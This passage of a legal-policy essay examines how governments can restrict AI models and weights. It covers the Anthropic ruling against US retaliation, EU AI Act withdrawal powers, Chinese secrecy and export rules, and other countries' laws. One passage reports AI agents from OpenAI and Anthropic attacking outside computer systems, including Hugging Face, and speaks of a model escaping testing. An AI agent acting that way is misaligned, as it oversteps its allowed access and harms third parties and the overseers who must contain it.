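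Anthropic was already in court over a different attempt to punish it. American defence agencies had used its models since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, and Amodei publicly defended them.

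On 27 February 2026 the President told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, and on 3 March his department formally designated it a supply chain risk. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures on 26 March.

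On 27 August, the judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the statute on supply chain risks. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures. The government had worried that Anthropic could secretly interfere with a model already in military use, but its lawyers later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' AI.

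Officials also undermined their own case. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth threatened to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply its models. The day after the department finalised the designation, one of his senior officials wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

Lin granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by a week. She rejected some claims, including an argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere. A narrower case about a different supply chain rule was still before the federal appeals court in Washington on 28 August, according to Fortune.

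The decision protects what a developer says about its models but leaves open whether the models themselves are speech. It matters for publication mainly as a check on government pressure. A company that lost its government business after refusing to delay a release and publicly explaining why could cite Lin's ruling. Its claim would be weaker if it had refused without explaining why, because it would have to identify the speech for which officials had punished it.

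## AI research and model weights under other legal systems

If the graduate student from Oregon had produced the same paper, training code and weights in Hamburg, Haifa or Shanghai, the First Amendment would not protect her. The European Union and China have the most detailed rules on AI models. Britain, Israel and Australia would rely mainly on older secrecy and export laws, and Germany could use such laws alongside EU rules.

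### How the EU can take a model off the market

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models and places most duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and supplies it to others. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of such models must also test them for misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, according to the news site Arab48.

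Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and ask providers to take measures. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures the Commission can request, which include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. The wording sets a surprisingly low threshold for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", whereas the Commission needs "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation before it can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for withdrawal, because EU law requires such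 measures to be proportionate.

Restricting a model could mean offering it only to approved customers. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products built on models, but the definitions are easy to adapt. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall aims to get copies back or disable them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do either quickly. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable within hours of the June 2026 US order. A company that has published the weights can take down the download page, but to recall the model it would have to ask strangers to delete their copies.

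Providers that publish a model's weights openly are exempt from certain documentation duties, but not from the copyright rules or the required summary of training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid the Commission's main powers by releasing a dangerous model openly. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes the exemption as unusual, since many regulatory frameworks don't yet distinguish open-weight models from proprietary ones.

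### Why a market rule is not a publication ban

The Commission can restrict only "making available on the market", which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition covers a start-up that gives away weights to attract customers but, by inference, probably not a student who posts them with her thesis.

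Her paper and training code are not models, so the Act gives the Commission no power to suppress them. A competitor could follow the paper and train an equivalent model the day after the Commission withdrew hers. The Act also does not make it a crime to keep a copy of a withdrawn model.

These limits should help the restriction survive in court. A judge would probably treat a withdrawal more like a product recall than press censorship, and would ask whether it was proportionate. The provider could still invoke freedom of expression and scientific research under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also has the right to be heard, and could ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The withdrawal would stay in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended it.

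A restriction on a hosted model would most likely end when the provider fixes the problem to the AI Office's satisfaction. If the weights are open, the restriction could remain legally valid for years after copies had made it ineffective.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

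In the autumn the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Lawyers disputed whether the Act covers models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That is a broad reading of a law about products on the market, and a provider might well challenge it.

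*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had asked both companies for more details. Campaigners were urging stronger measures, up to removing models from the market. The Commission is not known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model by early December.

### Chinese secrecy law and AI researchers

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret. Information becomes a state secret when an authorised body classifies it, so the law has no equivalent of the American "born secret" rule. The national or provincial secrecy office decides unclear cases.

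China's criminal law is broader, and punishes illegally supplying "state secrets or intelligence" to foreigners with up to life imprisonment, or death in the gravest cases. Since 2001 the Supreme People's Court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that concern national security and interests. Prosecutors could therefore argue that a researcher who sent an unclassified training method to a foreign laboratory had supplied intelligence. This is an inference from the wording, but a Chinese researcher would be unwise to ignore the risk.

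Restrictions on researchers' travel are harder to document, and the examples here come from press reports rather than published rules. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The next month, *The Information* reported that the parent company of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was holding some employees' passports. Travel restrictions also limit what researchers can say in person abroad more than what they can post online.

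### The export catalogue

China publishes a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. On 16 October 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies.

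Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December, although they are easy to mistake for rules already in force.

| Measure or event | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Companies must register before transferring or licensing the listed technologies abroad | In force since 16 October |
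| Companies need a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models | Proposed |
| Companies may not export certain AI tools for cyberattacks | Proposed |
| Open-source releases get automatic licences | Proposed |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers is exempt | Proposed |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, completed registration | Reported by a social media account linked to state television |

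The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that registration, which is not a licence, is meant to show officials what companies are exporting and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for imposing a registration duty alongside a draft catalogue.

The proposed licence would cover a model's weights, source code, architecture and training techniques if the model passed any one of three thresholds:

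- 10²⁶ calculations in training;
- two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights); or
- a place in the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, but four had reached the second. A student's model would normally fall far short of both. But this student had discovered a much cheaper way to train a model, and because the third threshold includes training efficiency, her weights and training code might still need a licence.

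A researcher who wanted to publish could probably get a licence easily. In answers reprinted by IT Home, China's commerce ministry said that open-source releases would receive automatic licences, so exporters could go ahead almost as soon as they filed. Technology that is already public would need no licence. This exclusion, like the one in American export law, doesn't settle whether the first publication needs permission. The automatic licence would make that question matter less, but it would still give officials advance notice of a release and a procedure they could later tighten.

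The ministry also said that foreigners could keep using the restricted models through apps and websites, because the weights would stay in China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export. The June order in the United States, by contrast, cut off foreigners' online access. The Chinese distinction is better suited to keeping technology in the country, but it does not stop a foreigner from asking a hosted model for help with a cyberattack.

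### Are Chinese developers already holding back?

Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' ability to help with cyberattacks. These changes followed the October proposal, but it may not have caused them. Alibaba, for example, may earn more from a model that customers can't run themselves.

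Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his July speech but also called for "security and controllability". Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

Under a separate rule, a developer must put a chatbot through a security assessment and file it with the internet regulator before offering it to the Chinese public (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The rule covers services rather than research, so it wouldn't prevent the student from publishing a paper.

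A Chinese exporter that is refused a licence can request an official review or sue. Few companies would want to fight a ministry whose approval they will need again, and Chinese courts don't strike down laws for violating free speech. A restriction would more likely end because the government changed its policy, or because foreign developers caught up. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue.

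### Britain, Germany, Israel and Australia

The following conclusions apply existing statutes to AI, and do not rest on any ruling about model weights.

| Country | Likeliest power over weights | Who decides | Review | What would probably end the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Export controls | Ministers | Judicial review, including under Article 10 | A finding that it was unnecessary, or copies abroad |
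| Germany | A foreign-trade order against one person or company | Economics ministry, with other ministries' agreement | Administrative courts | Expiry after six months, unless the government makes a regulation |
| Israel | A censor's ban | Chief military censor | Supreme Court | Publication abroad, or too little evidence of harm |
| Australia | A notice prohibiting publication of listed technology | Defence minister | Federal courts | A ruling that the list doesn't cover the weights, or copies abroad |

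The paper would be hardest to restrict in **Britain**. Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not use export controls to restrict ordinary scientific communication or stop people from making information public unless the restriction is necessary. This protection doesn't depend on whether the information is speech, so it could also cover code and perhaps weights. The National Security Act 2023 would not normally apply to a student who published without acting for a foreign power or intending to benefit one.

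UK ministers can stop a private deal more easily than open publication. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets them block a buyer from acquiring sensitive ideas or information. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Ministers could try to apply the Act to published weights, because an open licence also gives people a right to use an asset. But the Act was designed for identifiable buyers, and a court might be reluctant to extend it to everyone who can download the weights.

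In **Germany**, state-secrets law would probably not apply to the student if she posted her work openly, because no official agency had kept it secret. An order under the foreign-trade law is more plausible, and would work rather like an American "is informed" letter, except that it normally expires after six months. The government would have to show a specific danger and persuade a judge that posting a file counts as foreign trade. A ban on her paper would be much harder to defend, because the constitution prohibits censorship and gives scientific research especially strong protection.

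**Israel's** censor could ban all three items without deciding whether code or weights are speech. A general training method would almost never meet the near-certainty standard from *Schnitzer*, but weights might if tests showed that the model could disable a particular air-defence system. The censor's staff would need computers and specialists to run those tests, since they couldn't judge the weights by reading the file.

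In **Australia**, the restrictions depend on what the official list covers. A paper on training language models would probably qualify as basic scientific research, which the list excludes. Weights or code developed specifically to design chemical weapons could fall under an existing entry, which would make publishing them without approval an offence. The government would probably have to amend the list before it could restrict an ordinary language model. The implied freedom of political communication would probably protect weights no better than it protects a bare recipe.

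### One file in three jurisdictions

Suppose a company in Shanghai registers its new model and publishes the weights. An American platform hosts a copy. The European Commission evaluates the model, finds that it can help attackers take over hospital networks, and demands its withdrawal from the EU market.

The European Commission can require the Shanghai company to stop supplying the model in Europe, and can fine it if it refuses. Collecting the fine would be easier if the company had European customers or assets. The Chinese government could make the company delete the original file, but neither it nor the Commission could delete the American copy by giving orders to the company.

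The American platform would probably not count as the model's provider under the AI Act just for hosting it, because it didn't develop the model. European authorities could instead use the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission did this on 2 December 2026, when it questioned app stores, Google Search and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. Those apps are illegal in the EU, but the authorities would first have to establish that hosting a withdrawn model was also unlawful.

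The platform would probably block the file for European visitors, who could get around the block with a VPN. If European authorities ordered worldwide deletion, the platform could ask an American court to refuse to enforce the order, as Google did after the Canadian order in *Equustek*.

An engineer in Lyon who had already downloaded the weights could keep them. If she built a commercial product on them, regulators could act against the product. A European cloud company could refuse to run the model, but only if it knew which file its customer was using.

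### Could a ban on open weights work?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban would be enforceable because users need either a platform such as Hugging Face to download the model or a cloud company to run it, and the government can reach both. It adds that governments still outlaw guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws.

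This argument is good for businesses, which won't build products on an illegal model, but weaker for determined attackers, who can share files directly and rent computers abroad. At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, but running it at a useful speed requires expensive specialised hardware. Cloud companies could therefore be an obstacle to a small criminal group using a model that large, but not to someone using a model small enough to run on a laptop.

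According to an article in Just Security, export controls can gain time but will probably fail once developers in many countries are adapting open models. Users can also switch to a different model. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that, the day after the US order of 12 June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

A European ban would also do little to stop attackers outside Europe. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If one of those countries had banned the model, its own companies would have lost a cheap tool, but hackers abroad could still have used it against them. A ban would protect that country only if it also covered the places where attackers live or rent computers.

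*Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes making the main decision before a model is released. It notes that users can remove a published model's safeguards, and recommends allowing more openness only as developers demonstrate that a model is safe. Such a rule would have to bind the Shanghai company before it posted the file, and the Commission could bind the company only if it had enough business in Europe to care about complying.
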